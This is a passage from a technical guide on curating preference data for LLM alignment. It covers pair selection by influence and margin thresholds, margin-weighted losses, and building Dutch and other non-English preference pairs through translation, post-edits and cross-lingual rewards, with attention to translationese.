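A pair that helps one model can harm another, according to Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*. They measured each pair's influence as the dot product of the gradient of the loss on that pair and the gradient of the average loss on a validation set. A large positive value means a training step on the pair should also lower the validation loss.

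They computed this for 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs and two small models, then continued training on the third of the pairs with the lowest, middle or highest influence. Training on the lowest third raised the loss on separate test pairs. Training on the highest third lowered it at first, then raised it as the model overfitted to a narrow group of pairs. Only the middle third lowered it steadily. These results, like those of Xiao and colleagues, favour the middle of a range over its top.

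Computing influence for 5,000 pairs takes about ten hours on a model with a billion parameters. The paper's practical method approximates it in five minutes from two quantities: the implicit reward margin after a short period of training, and the difference in loss between the current model and a copy trained on validation data. It keeps the pairs that fall in the middle range of both. The table compares this method with other ways of selecting 64% of UltraFeedback, using each model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval against its own SFT version.

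| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 78.4% | 63.9% |
| Random 64% | 75.9% | 64.1% |
| Selected by GPT-4's scores | 81.1% | 63.8% |
| Selected by a reward model | 83.8% | 69.4% |
| Selected by the model's own margins | 87.1% | 71.5% |

On Vicuna-Bench, a small set of questions, selecting pairs by GPT-4's scores raised Llama's win rate from 73.8% to 80.3% but lowered Qwen's from 62.1% to 52.2%. The selected pairs also overlapped more between models of the same family than between families. This is indirect evidence about $t$, because the best method here didn't use rating margins, but it suggests that a threshold tuned on one model needs retesting on the next. When random selection removed 36% of the pairs, Llama lost 2.5 points and Qwen lost none, which gives curators an idea of the effect of using a smaller dataset.

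The distribution of scores matters too. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, set an upper limit from the data. They build on SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, and measure how strongly the starting model already favours the chosen answer. If $a_w$ and $a_l$ are the average log-probabilities per token of the two answers, the gap is

$$g=\frac{a_w-a_l}{|a_w+a_l|}$$

which always lies between −1 and 1. With $a_w=-0.5$ and $a_l=-1.5$, for example, $g=0.5$. Training widens each pair's gap until it reaches a limit, $\xi$, after which the pair has almost no effect.

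Fan and colleagues set $\xi$ at a percentile of the gaps before training. They use the 95th percentile when a strong reward model built the pairs, because a strong model can rank close answers and so produces many small gaps. They use the 99.9th percentile for a weaker reward model. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, $\xi$ was 0.35 on a dataset scored by a strong reward model and 0.9 on one scored by a weaker one. The example pair with a gap of 0.5 would be nearly inactive in the first case and fully active in the second.

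Moving the limit from the 95th to the 90th percentile lowered the length-controlled win rate on the first dataset only slightly, from 57.5% to 56.4%. The treatment of pairs above the limit mattered much more. When the loss pulled their gaps back down to $\xi$ instead of leaving them alone, the win rate fell to 21.7%, below the untrained model's 24.0%. An upper limit should therefore stop training on easy pairs without shrinking the gaps the model has already learned.

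These gaps come from the model rather than a judge, so their values can't be reused as rating margins. But a rating margin can also be set at a percentile, which adapts to the data, unlike a fixed number. Changing the margins may also require a different $\beta$. Fan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate from 43% to 33% on pairs with small gaps, but raised it from 7% to 31% on pairs with large ones.

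### Using the margin as a weight

A cut-off at $t$ discards pairs with margins just below $t$ and gives those just above it the same weight as the pair with the widest margin. A curator can instead keep every pair and give more weight to those with wider margins. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, using data in which people had graded the strength of each preference.

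Three to five annotators compared each pair of answers and rated one slightly better, better or much better, which counted as a strength of 1, 2 or 3. They couldn't declare a tie, but they could reject both answers as invalid. Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar ratings for each pair. They then dropped the 10% of pairs on which even these three ratings differed widely and the 22% whose average rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs.

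The same annotators had also scored each answer separately on a five-point scale. The rating margin, meaning the difference between two answers' helpfulness scores, correlated strongly with the graded preference (0.90). But when the two scores were equal, annotators still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of cases. A coarse scale therefore misses some real preferences that a direct comparison can recover.

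Let $d$ be the difference in reward between the two answers and $k$ the strength of the preference. Wang and colleagues compared three losses:

$$\text{regular: }-\log\sigma(d),\qquad \text{margin: }-\log\sigma(d-k),\qquad \text{scaled: }-k\log\sigma(d)$$

The margin loss is the idea behind offset DPO, with $k$ as the offset. The scaled loss has the same effect as repeating a strong pair three times in the dataset. The weights in the gradient show how they differ:

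| Reward difference | Regular | Margin, $k=1$ | Margin, $k=3$ | Scaled, $k=1$ | Scaled, $k=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

At the start of training, the margin loss gives strong and slight preferences similar weight, but it keeps increasing the reward difference for strong ones long after the other losses have nearly stopped doing so. The scaled loss always gives a strong preference three times the weight of a slight one with the same reward difference.

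The scaled loss produced better reward models. On RewardBench, models trained from scratch scored 92.7 with the scaled loss and 91.5 with either the regular or the margin loss. For DPO, the choice of loss made no measurable difference. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model had length-controlled win rates of 40.4% with the regular loss, 41.1% with the margin loss and 41.0% with the scaled loss, each with a standard error of about 1.7 points. Its Arena-Hard scores were between 52.6 and 52.9. These differences are too small to support Wang and colleagues' claim that scaled DPO is the best of the three.

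The test was also narrow, because they had removed the least certain pairs before training. Weighting may have more effect on a dataset that still contains them. A curator who tries it on UltraFeedback should cap the weight. Without a cap, the hyena pair, with its margin of 8, would get sixteen times the weight of a pair with a margin of 0.5, and the results on extreme pairs give no reason to think it teaches sixteen times as much.

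### Choosing a threshold from a histogram

Margins in UltraFeedback Binarized mostly come in steps of half a point. Based on the thresholds that Pang and colleagues tested, about 7,400 pairs have a margin of 0, 11,300 have a margin of 0.5, 12,000 have a margin of 1, and 30,400 have a margin of 1.5 or more. A threshold between two steps has about the same effect as one at the higher step, so the useful options are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and so on.

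The judge's error helps to choose among them. Take the judge from the near-tie example, whose repeated scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, or about 0.71 for the difference between two answers. If all true differences were equally likely beforehand, an observed margin of 0.5 would point the right way 76% of the time, a margin of 1 would do so 92% of the time, and a margin of 1.5 would do so 98% of the time. Applied to the bars, this gives:

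| Threshold | Pairs kept | Share of dataset | Estimated share in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61,100 | 100% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 53,700 | 88% | 7% |
| 1 | 42,400 | 69% | 3% |
| 1.5 | 30,400 | 50% | Under 2% |

The first row counts half of the ties as wrong. Raising the margin from 0.5 to 1 removes about 2,700 wrong labels and 8,600 right ones. Raising it to 1.5 removes about another 900 wrong labels and 11,100 right ones, which is not worthwhile. With this judge, 1 is a reasonable starting point, and 0.5 is safer if pairs are scarce.

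For two answers per prompt, the same calculation gives a rule-of-thumb $t$ of about twice the standard deviation of the judge's repeated scores. If the pair is the best and worst of four answers, about 3.6 times the standard deviation is safer, because equally good answers will then pass less than 5% of the time. Both figures are on the low side, because small true differences are more common than large ones and repeated scoring doesn't reveal errors that the judge makes every time, such as scoring long answers too highly.

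Setting the quality floor requires a separate histogram of the chosen answers' scores. A curator can start with the lowest score at which a sample of chosen answers is still worth imitating. The next step is to count how many pairs the floor removes beyond those that $t$ has already removed. If it removes few, the margin filter had already removed most of the pairs that the floor would exclude. The floor can be lower for hard tasks, because a low score on a hard prompt may be the best that any model managed.

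Before setting an upper limit on the margin, the curator should read the 50 or 100 pairs with the widest margins. Scoring errors, such as the false tens in UltraFeedback, collect among these pairs and should be corrected rather than filtered out with a limit. If the labels are right but the rejected answers are empty, garbled or in the wrong language, a less flawed rejected answer to the same prompt will usually teach the model more. A dataset with only four answers per prompt, all from ordinary models, may not need an upper limit.

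If the filter removes far more pairs from some tasks than from others, setting each task's threshold at the same percentile of its own margins will keep the mix of tasks closer to the original. The last step is to train one model on the filtered dataset and another on a random selection of the same size from the unfiltered dataset, with $\beta$ tuned for each. If the second model performs as well as the first, the threshold has only made the dataset smaller.

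## Building preference pairs in another language

Most public preference data is in English, so a curator who wants a Dutch or Hebrew chat model usually starts from an English dataset. Its scores and "chosen" labels apply to the English answers and may not hold in the new language, depending on how the curator adapts the data.

### Four routes

The quickest method is to translate the prompt and both answers and keep the English label. *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026), a report on a family of Hebrew models, applies this method to 150,000 English pairs sampled from a Tulu preference mixture. The developers translated the pairs with their own 24-billion-parameter base model and mixed English and Hebrew in equal parts.

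A curator can also translate only the prompts and have models answer them in the target language. This limits translation errors to the prompts, but the old scores no longer apply, so somebody has to rate the new answers.

Translation companies produce preference pairs as a by-product of post-editing, in which a person corrects a machine translation. The corrected text becomes the chosen answer and the raw translation becomes the rejected one. Where no good judge exists for a language, a model trained on English preference data can rank answers in that language.

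| Route | Who writes the answers | Where the order comes from | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate whole pairs | The translator, from English originals | English ratings | The label no longer fits |
| Translate prompts only | Models, in the target language | New ratings | A judge that is weak in the language |
| Post-edit | A translation system and a human editor | The correction | The pairs teach only translation |
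| Carry over from English | Usually the model being trained | An English-aligned model or an English answer | English standards where they don't apply |

### How a correct label becomes wrong

A translation inconsistency is a translation error that changes how a pair's prompt and two answers fit together. The simplest kind is uneven translation, where one answer is translated worse than the other or stays partly in English. *CAPO* (Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal, 2025) gives two German versions of a sentence about a traitor, one ending with "Verräter" and the other with the English word "Turncoat". The pair correctly marks the "Turncoat" version as rejected, but in a translated chat pair the same error could just as easily appear in the chosen answer.

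Other faults arise when the prompt sets a task that depends on the wording of the original language. Suppose it asks for a reply of exactly five words. "The railway station is closed" is chosen, and "The railway station is closed today" is rejected because it has six. In Dutch, the chosen answer becomes "Het treinstation is gesloten", which has four words, and the rejected one becomes "Het treinstation is vandaag gesloten", which has five, so only the rejected answer now follows the instruction. Spelling questions have the same problem, since "strawberry" has three r's and the Dutch "aardbei" has one. A couplet that rhymes "cat" with "hat" loses its rhyme when the words become "kat" and "hoed".

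Even without such constraints, translation adds noise to the ratings. In the threshold calculation, the judge's repeated scores had a standard deviation of 0.5, and a margin of 1 identified the better answer 92% of the time. If translation also changes each answer's quality by a random amount with the same standard deviation, that figure drops to 84%. A margin threshold set on the English scores is therefore too low for the translated pairs.

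*M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) translated a benchmark of human-checked preference pairs into 23 languages and tested how often reward models picked the marked answer. Compared with English, accuracy was 3 percentage points lower on average for language models prompted as judges and more than 8 points lower for other kinds of reward model. Among the ten best models, accuracy fell by about 6 points on ordinary chat and 2 on reasoning, where answers are more often either right or wrong. The models' choices on the same pair also varied between languages.

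Some of that loss must come from judges being weaker outside English. But Gureja and colleagues also found that better translations raised the models' accuracy, which suggests that poor translation had made some of the labeled preferences less clear or reversed them.

### Catching the faults

Most curators begin with a language identifier, a small program that predicts what language a text is in. If used carelessly, it deletes every translation exercise and many answers that consist mostly of code. The filter in *ReasonXL* (2026), a multilingual corpus of reasoning data, first strips code, formulas and web addresses. It then removes a sample for being in the wrong language only if the prompt is in the target language and contains no request for another one. A separate check finds translated answers whose prompts stayed in English. For preference data, the identifier has to run on each answer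 separately, because otherwise it can miss a short English answer paired with a long Dutch one.

Translation models also add their own text or refuse to translate. *PosIR* (2026), a multilingual search benchmark, searched for 118 unwanted openings and found only 54 affected records among 17.7 million. It also removed 2,223 documents and 26 queries that the model had refused to translate, along with abnormally long outputs.

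Vajda, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2025), in *Improving LLMs for Machine Translation Using Synthetic Preference Data*, found language and formatting errors in 12% of the Wikipedia articles that a 9-billion-parameter Slovene model translated. To build preference pairs, they had two models translate each article. If one translation was in the wrong language or less than half as long as the source text, they marked it as rejected. They also added phrases such as "Slovene translation:" to the start of good translations and marked the results as rejected, to teach the model not to open that way. In the remaining pairs, the two translations' scores had to differ by more than 0.05 on COMET, a learned measure of translation quality. After DPO on these pairs, the error rate fell to 0.8%.

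A curator who translates whole chat pairs could use the same kind of score to check each translated answer against its English original. A wide gap between the two scores means translation degraded one answer more than the other, so the curator should re-rate or remove the pair.

Translating the parts of a preference pair separately can introduce subtler errors. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) shows that when a multiple-choice question is translated separately from its options, a gendered word in the question may fit only one option and give away the answer. A chat answer translated without its prompt can also use a different term from the one in the translated prompt, so the translator should see the prompt and both answers together.

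Finding prompts that don't fit the language takes a person or a strong model. Gureja and colleagues had people review the translations and dropped prompts with several errors or concepts specific to English, which left 2,869 of the original 2,985 pairs. Prompts can also be rewritten instead of dropped. In *The Art of Asking*, Mora, Aryabumi and colleagues (2025) had a model make translated prompts more natural and then adapt them to the local culture, before another step generated the answers. In their German example, the first change turns a question about Thanksgiving food into one about "Erntedankfest", the German harvest festival, and the second turns it into one about Christmas. A model fine-tuned on answers to the more natural prompts beat one trained on the plain translations in 57.7% of comparisons on difficult user requests, and cultural adaptation raised this to 65.7%. These models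 were trained with SFT rather than on preferences, but a preference dataset built on translated prompts has the same problem of prompts that don't fit the language.

Manual checks tend to be small. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), which describes Arabic and English alignment data, reports that team members reviewed 50 translated samples from each team to check that the meaning was preserved. A reviewer who finds no faults in 50 samples can't rule out a fault rate of nearly 6%. Checking for preserved meaning is also too weak a test for preference pairs, since both Dutch sentences about the railway station pass it.

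### The Dutch preference data, step by step

*GEITje 7B Ultra* (Vanroy, 2024) describes what it calls the first preference dataset for Dutch, and it is a good example because it documents both a crude version and a repaired one. The starting point was GEITje, a version of Mistral 7B that other developers had trained further on 10 billion tokens of Dutch.

GPT-4 translated the first user message of each UltraFeedback conversation into Dutch. Vanroy discarded the English answers and had GPT-4 and GEITje-7B-chat, an existing chat version of the Dutch model, write new ones. In the first version of the dataset, GPT-4's answer was always labelled as chosen, without checking that it was better. Intel's Orca pairs follow the same rule.

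Vanroy then removed every sample that

- a language identifier did not mark as Dutch in all the generated text,
- contained non-Latin characters,
- used a phrase such as "AI-assistent" or "AI-model",
- mentioned ChatGPT, GPT-3, GPT-4 or ShareGPT,
- referred to a knowledge cut-off, or
- contained an apology such as "sorry" or "spijt me" ("I'm sorry").

This left 48,228 training pairs and 5,359 test pairs, about 16% fewer in total than the number of prompts in UltraFeedback. Microsoft's content filter caused part of the loss by blocking some requests to GPT-4.

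The phrase filters are an easy way to help prevent a Dutch model from identifying itself as ChatGPT, but they also remove legitimate text, such as a request for help with a letter of apology or a question about what GPT-4 is. The script filter would remove a question about the Greek alphabet.

The apology filter matters most, because refusals often open with an apology. It removed pairs that taught the model to refuse, where GPT-4 apologised and declined a harmful request that the Dutch model complied with, as well as pairs that taught it not to refuse needlessly, where the Dutch model apologised and GPT-4 helped. The net effect could go either way. Vanroy didn't measure it, since the evaluation used only ScandEval, a set of tests for Scandinavian and Germanic languages that doesn't cover refusals.

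DPO on this first version produced the released model, GEITje 7B Ultra. With $\beta=0.01$, the output was repetitive and contained made-up information, so Vanroy settled on 0.1. The released model averaged 35.4 on ScandEval, compared with 31.7 after SFT and 34.8 for the newest existing chat version of GEITje. Vanroy warns that these tests measure little of a model's fluency in Dutch. Mistral 7B scored 39.1, although it is far less usable as a Dutch assistant.

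In the later, cleaned version, GEITje 7B Ultra wrote the answers that compete with GPT-4's, and GPT-4 rated both from 1 to 5 for quality of Dutch, helpfulness and conciseness. The one with the higher average became the chosen answer, with ties going to GPT-4. This is an improvement, because the rating is done in Dutch and includes the quality of the language. But GPT-4 still judges its own answers, and the tie rule favours its style. The released GEITje 7B Ultra supplied answers for the cleaned data, so it can't have learned from that data, and its results are no evidence that the cleaning helped.

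(A Dutch version of the Orca pairs, with translated system messages, never got such ratings. GPT-4's answer is still always the chosen one there.)

### What the high-quality rule really selects

The cleaned data also has a smaller, high-quality subset. It includes a pair if both answers average at least 4.0, no single score is below 3.5, and the averages differ by 0.25 to 2.0. Vanroy says this keeps the samples competitive.

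The upper limit can never exclude anything. Both averages lie between 4 and 5, so they can't differ by more than 1.

The other thresholds depend on the scale the judge used. GPT-4 rated one criterion at a time, using a prompt that describes the options 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and gives 3 as an example of a valid reply. The scores are therefore whole numbers, and "no score below 3.5" means all six must be 4 or 5. This already guarantees averages of at least 4.0. The only possible averages are 4, 4.33, 4.67 and 5, so the smallest difference above zero is 0.33, and the lower limit of 0.25 removes only exact ties.

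So the four conditions amount to two: every score is a 4 or a 5, and the totals differ. Some invented examples, with scores in the order Dutch, helpfulness, conciseness:

| GPT-4's answer | GEITje's answer | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 4, 4, 4 | 1.00 | Kept, with the widest possible margin |
| 5, 5, 4 | 5, 4, 4 | 0.33 | Kept |
| 5, 4, 4 | 4, 5, 4 | 0 | Removed as a tie |
| 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 3 | 0.67 | Removed because of the 3 |
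| 4, 5, 4 | 5, 4, 5 | 0.33 | Kept, with the less helpful answer chosen |

The result in the last row arises because the three criteria have equal weight and two of them concern form. A margin of 0.33 also reflects a difference of only one point on one criterion. If repeated ratings on each criterion vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.5, the earlier rule of thumb gives a minimum margin of about 0.58. The smallest possible margin above that is 0.67, a total difference of two points across the criteria.

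The floor on the rejected answer also keeps prompts that a 7-billion-parameter Dutch model already answers well and drops those it answers badly, which are the ones it most needs to learn from. A floor on the chosen answer alone would avoid this.

### Letting the model answer in its own words

Dutch answers can also come from the model being trained instead of GPT-4. In *CroCo*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) translated 20,000 English prompts into six European languages, including Dutch, and had the model write 64 answers to each before training it. They scored the answers with a reward model and paired the best one with the one closest to two standard deviations below the prompt's mean score. This is close to the pairing that Xiao and colleagues found best in English.

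The reward model was trained only on English preferences, although it was built on a multilingual language model. It might score all Danish answers lower than English ones, but this doesn't matter for DPO, which only requires answers to the same Danish prompt to be ranked correctly.

On a set of language and knowledge tests, EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 combinations of language and training mix, usually by about a point. The scores of a smaller model, aya-3B, changed little, by −0.5 to +0.6 points. The paper's text reports 11 gains for aya-3B, but its table shows seven. On open-ended requests, both models beat their untrained versions in all seven main languages according to one judge, with length-controlled win rates of 54 to 66%. That judge and the reward model are both from the Qwen family, so they may favor the same kinds of responses. With a second judge, the gains were smaller, and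 the trained aya-3B did slightly worse than its untrained version in Danish and English.

The same study gives a rough idea of how much translated answers hurt performance. SFT on translated answers lowered EuroLLM-9B's scores by about 3.5 points on average in the six languages, while SFT on its own best answers lowered them by 0.9. For aya-3B, however, SFT on its own answers worked no better than SFT on translated ones. In preference training, answers from other models reduced the benefit.

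### Choosing the answer that agrees with the English one

If a model is better in English than in Thai or Russian, its English answer can serve as a reference. LIDR, an earlier method, uses a crude version of this idea. It has the model translate its English answer, then labels the translation as chosen and the model's original answer in the other language as rejected.

*CM-Align* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses the English answer only for comparison. The model writes 30 answers to a prompt in each language. The method picks the English answer that agrees best with the other 29, on the theory that a model's errors vary more than its correct answers. In each other language, the answer closest to this reference becomes the chosen one and the furthest becomes the rejected one, so both come from the model and neither is a translation.

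The measure of closeness depends on the task. For math it is whether the final numbers match, for code it is a program similarity score, and for general requests it is the cosine similarity of the answers' embeddings. If the answers don't differ by this measure, the prompt is dropped.

They trained three small models on English prompts and translations into Chinese, Spanish, French and Russian, with 4,500 prompts per language for math, 2,000 for code and 1,500 for general requests. The averages below include languages left out of training. Scores for general requests are length-controlled win rates against GPT-3.5. MAPO, another earlier method, ranks answers by the probability a translation model assigns them given the English answer.

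| Task and model | Untuned | LIDR | MAPO | CM-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, Llama 3.2 3B | 58.8 | 57.3 | 60.2 | 65.1 |
| Math, Qwen2.5 3B | 57.0 | 55.6 | 60.0 | 60.7 |
| Math, Llama 3 8B | 57.9 | 54.5 | 60.2 | 61.2 |
| Code, Llama 3.2 3B | 29.4 | 16.1 | 37.8 | 47.4 |
| Code, Qwen2.5 3B | 46.5 | 55.0 | 48.1 | 59.0 |
| Code, Llama 3 8B | 38.9 | 42.4 | 49.1 | 53.3 |
| General, Llama 3.2 3B | 33.6 | 20.5 | 39.5 | 42.8 |
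| General, Qwen2.5 3B | 26.2 | 21.4 | 32.9 | 40.4 |
| General, Llama 3 8B | 44.1 | 42.7 | 51.2 | 55.3 |

Always choosing the translated answer left the model worse than before in seven of nine cases. With Llama 3.2 3B, the win rate on general requests in Spanish fell from 27.7% to 7.0%. It rose from 64.1% to 72.9% in English, where the method instead chooses the original answer and rejects a translation into English. In both languages the model moved towards the kind of text marked as chosen, and when that text was translated, the model also picked up any loss of fluency.

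The math data explains much of CM-Align's lead because its labels can be checked. A useful pair has a correct chosen answer and an incorrect rejected one. CM-Align produced such pairs 79 to 92% of the time, LIDR 15 to 20%, and random selection 9 to 14%. The choice of measure also mattered, because two math solutions can read almost alike but end in different numbers. When Zhang, Liang and colleagues used embedding similarity for math as well, Llama 3.2 3B scored 57.8, below its untuned score of 58.8.

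General requests still rely on embeddings. Their answers should go through a language check first, since an answer accidentally written in English might look closest to an English reference. Agreement with the English reference is also the wrong standard for questions with local answers, such as which number to call in an emergency.

### Scoring foreign answers against English prompts

A model trained with DPO can also score answers, through its implicit reward. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, use this reward outside English. They start from a Llama 3 8B model that has been through DPO on the English UltraFeedback. To score a German answer $y$, they pair it with the English prompt $x_{\text{en}}$, preceded by an instruction $p$ to answer in German:

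$$R(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid p,x_{\text{en}})}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid p,x_{\text{en}})}-\alpha|y|$$

The last term penalizes length. The model writes ten answers to each of 3,000 translated prompts, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt form a pair. The model is then trained on these pairs using DPO with an added SFT term on the chosen answer. The improved model repeats the whole process once.

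The alternatives are to score the German answer with the German prompt, or to translate the answer into English first. Yang and colleagues compared the three methods by having GPT-4o judge 100 pairs per language. Averaged over Spanish, Russian, German and French, GPT-4o agreed with the order in 65% of pairs for their method, 56% for prompts in the original language, and 47% for answers translated into English, which is no better than chance. An ordinary multilingual reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes reached 62%, and the new method's three-point lead over it is within the noise for 400 pairs. The poor result for translated answers is too large to be noise, which is a good reason for a curator to let the judge read the answer in the language the user will see.

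After two rounds, the average length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo across five languages rose from 12.3% to 18.2%. The raw rate rose more, from 13.7% to 26.4%, partly because the answers grew by a third despite the length penalty. For lower-resource languages, the paper reports only raw rates. Bengali rose from 4.4% to 14.1% and Thai from 14.2% to 29.6%, but Swahili rose only from 3.4% to 6.3%. When a model rarely writes good answers in a language, any scorer has few good ones to choose from.

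### Corrections as preferences

Post-edits, which are machine translations corrected by a person, can be made into preference pairs without a judge because the person has already decided what was wrong. For CAPO, Pokharel and colleagues used 100 post-edited translations from English into each of eight languages. In each pair, the prompt is a request to translate, the corrected text is the chosen response, and the machine's version is the rejected response.

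Editors often leave the machine translation unchanged, though. One of the two sample pairs printed in the paper has the same German sentence on both sides, which gives DPO no training signal. *LocQE* (2026), which trains models to estimate translation quality, kept a pair only if the final text differed from the machine's. This left few pairs in one public corpus, because much of the text had never needed an edit. Real edits can also be small, and likelihood displacement is most likely when two answers share most of their wording.

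Pokharel and colleagues respond to such close pairs with a new loss. It drops the reference model and adds a ratio of log-probabilities to the usual difference:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\big[\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big]+\alpha\,\frac{\log\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\log\pi(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

The paper says that the ratio grows as the model becomes more confident in the chosen answer. As printed, the ratio shrinks instead, because log-probabilities are negative. With −20 for the chosen answer and −40 for the rejected one, the ratio is 0.5, and with the values swapped it is 2. At the paper's settings, $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=2$, the formula would even lower the chosen answer's probability whenever the rejected answer's log-probability is above −20, which is common for short sentences. Either the code differs from the formula or the method works for a different reason than the one given.

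The results are modest. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 7.03 on a seven-language version of MT-Bench before training, 7.09 after DPO and 7.40 after CAPO, though both methods lowered its German score. CAPO also beat DPO by 16% at giving the preferred translation a higher probability than the rejected one, but this test favours CAPO. The test ignores the reference model, as CAPO's loss does, while DPO trains only how the probabilities change relative to the reference model.

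There are only 800 pairs, all of them translation requests, so this is weak evidence that post-edits can improve a chat model. Post-edits suit a curator who is building a translation model, perhaps the one that will translate the prompts.

### A working order

For a chat model, translating the prompts and rating fresh answers is the best default, provided that some available model writes the language well and some judge reads it well. If neither exists, carrying preferences over from English is worth trying before translating whole pairs. The steps come in this order:

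1. Repair the English records and remove benchmark questions.
2. Set aside prompts that depend on English spelling, rhyme, word counts or customs, then rewrite or drop them.
3. Translate the prompts. If the answers have to be translated too, give the translator the prompt and both answers together.
4. Check the translations for the wrong language, missing text, stray openings and refusals, sparing prompts that ask for another language.
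5. Generate answers in the target language, several of them from the model to be trained. Run the language and length checks on each answer.
6. Read a sample of what each phrase filter removes, and count the refusals among it, before deleting anything.
7. Rate the answers in the target language, including the quality of the language itself. Only now mark one as chosen. Whole translated pairs need this step as well, since their English labels are at best a first guess.
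8. Drop ties and set the minimum margin from the new scores, after listing which values the rating scale can produce.
9. Have a fluent speaker choose the better answer in about 100 pairs with the labels hidden. If the speaker often disagrees with the judge, change the judge or its prompt and return to step 7.

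## What translated data teaches besides the preference

A translated preference pair can have the right label, correct grammar and no leftover English, and still read like a translation. Linguists call the traits that mark a text as translated "translationese", a term from Martin Gellerstam's 1986 study of Swedish novels translated from English. DPO trains a model on any consistent difference between chosen and rejected answers, so the model can learn these traits along with the preference. It can also learn the laws, manners and refusal habits reflected in the English labels.

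### How a translation gives itself away

Some translationese shows in a single sentence. Kunz (2026), in *Preferences for Idiomatic Language are Acquired Slowly — and Forgotten Quickly*, and Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann (2026), in *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation*, give Swedish examples:

| English | Literal Swedish | More natural Swedish |
|---|---|---|
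| A silly thing happened | En fånig sak hände | Något fånigt hände ("something silly happened") |
| Let us take a look | Låt oss ta en titt | Kom så kollar vi ("come, then we check") |
| I enjoy drawing | Jag njuter av att rita | Jag tycker om att rita |
| Simone, your gift | Simone, din gåva | Simone, din present (*gåva* sounds too formal) |

A Swede would understand all the literal versions, and a grammar checker would pass them.

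Other traits appear only across many texts. Guo, Conia and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?*, counted grammatical patterns in Chinese text written by Llama 3.1. English speakers join adjectives with "and", as in "blue and white", where Chinese writers often leave the conjunction out. This pattern appeared 37 times per 40,000 three-word sequences in native English, 4 times in native Chinese and 22 times in the model's Chinese. No single instance is wrong, and when the researchers asked people to rate individual texts for naturalness, they found it hard.

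Translated text also carries traces of its source language. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (Kunz, 2026) trained a separate small model on English text translated from each of 24 languages. Models whose source languages were similar predicted each other's training text better, and none predicted native English as well as a model trained on native English did. If a curator translates the chosen and rejected answers with different systems or from different languages, DPO therefore probably has an extra difference to learn.

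### What the loss predicts

Suppose that a share $p$ of the chosen answers and a share $q$ of the rejected ones have some trait of translation, and that the trait is unrelated to everything else in the answer. Under the DPO optimum that Pan and colleagues derived, training multiplies the model's odds of showing the trait by

$$\left(\frac{p/(1-p)}{q/(1-q)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If $p=q$, the factor is 1 and the odds stay where they were. With $\beta=0.1$, a trait in 52% of chosen and 50% of rejected answers gives a factor of 2.2. Real training stops well short of this, but the direction should hold. It depends on how the pairs came about:

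| Source of the pairs | Side with the translationese | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|
| One system translates both answers | Both, about equally | Little change |
| The translated answer is always the chosen one | Chosen | More translationese |
| The translated answer usually loses to one written directly in the language | Mostly rejected | Less translationese |
| The model in training writes both answers | Both, at the model's own level | Little change |

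The claim of "little change" assumes plain DPO. If the curator first runs SFT on the translated chosen answers, or adds an SFT term to the loss as Yang and colleagues did, the model learns to imitate those answers in full, including their translationese, even though the rejected answers have it too. Two translations by one system can also differ in how literal they sound. Idiomatic English is easier to mistranslate than a plain list of facts, so if the judge preferred the livelier English answers, the chosen answers may contain more translationese.

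All of this is a prediction from the loss function. A direct test would take the same pairs and translate only the chosen responses, only the rejected ones, or both, then train a model on each version and have native speakers compare the results. None of the studies below does this, but several offer evidence about parts of the prediction.

### Evidence from preference pairs

Guo and colleagues used translationese for the rejected answers. The chosen answers came from datasets originally written in Chinese, and a model produced each rejected answer by translating the chosen one into English and back. They kept a pair only if its two answers had a BLEU overlap of 0.15 to 0.9. Below that range, the translation had probably changed the meaning, and above it, the two versions were too alike to differ in style. They also dropped answers of fewer than ten words.

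They measured how far the models' Chinese was from human Chinese, in vocabulary and sentence structure, before and after DPO on these pairs. On question answering, the structural gap fell from 12.2 to between 9.4 and 9.8 for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 12.3 to between 10.8 and 11.2 for Qwen2 7B. Most changes in essays were smaller, and the vocabulary gap never changed by much more than a point. The gap shrank in 15 of the 16 comparisons, though in three of them by less than 0.1. Scores on a Chinese knowledge exam did not fall.

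This fits the prediction, but the rejected answers were all rewritten by a model, so the trained models may have learned to avoid machine-written prose in general. Simple paraphrases worked almost as well as back-translations when used as rejected answers, which suggests that translation accounts for only part of the effect.

LIDR comes closest to testing the opposite labelling, since it marks the translated answer as chosen in every language but English. Llama 3.2 3B did worse in Spanish and better in English under that method, which also fits the prediction. But win rates measure overall quality, so they don't show how much of the change was in fluency.

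Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, tried to steer a model away from translationese. One Cohere model answered each prompt in English, and a translation system translated the answer into the target language. A second Cohere model, built for multilingual use, answered directly in that language. The translated answer ranked lower in 91% of pairs. DPO on such pairs should, by its formula, push strongly against translationese. However, the translated answers also came from the weaker model, and the study reports overall win rates, so its results can't confirm the effect on fluency.

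### Fine-tuning on translated answers

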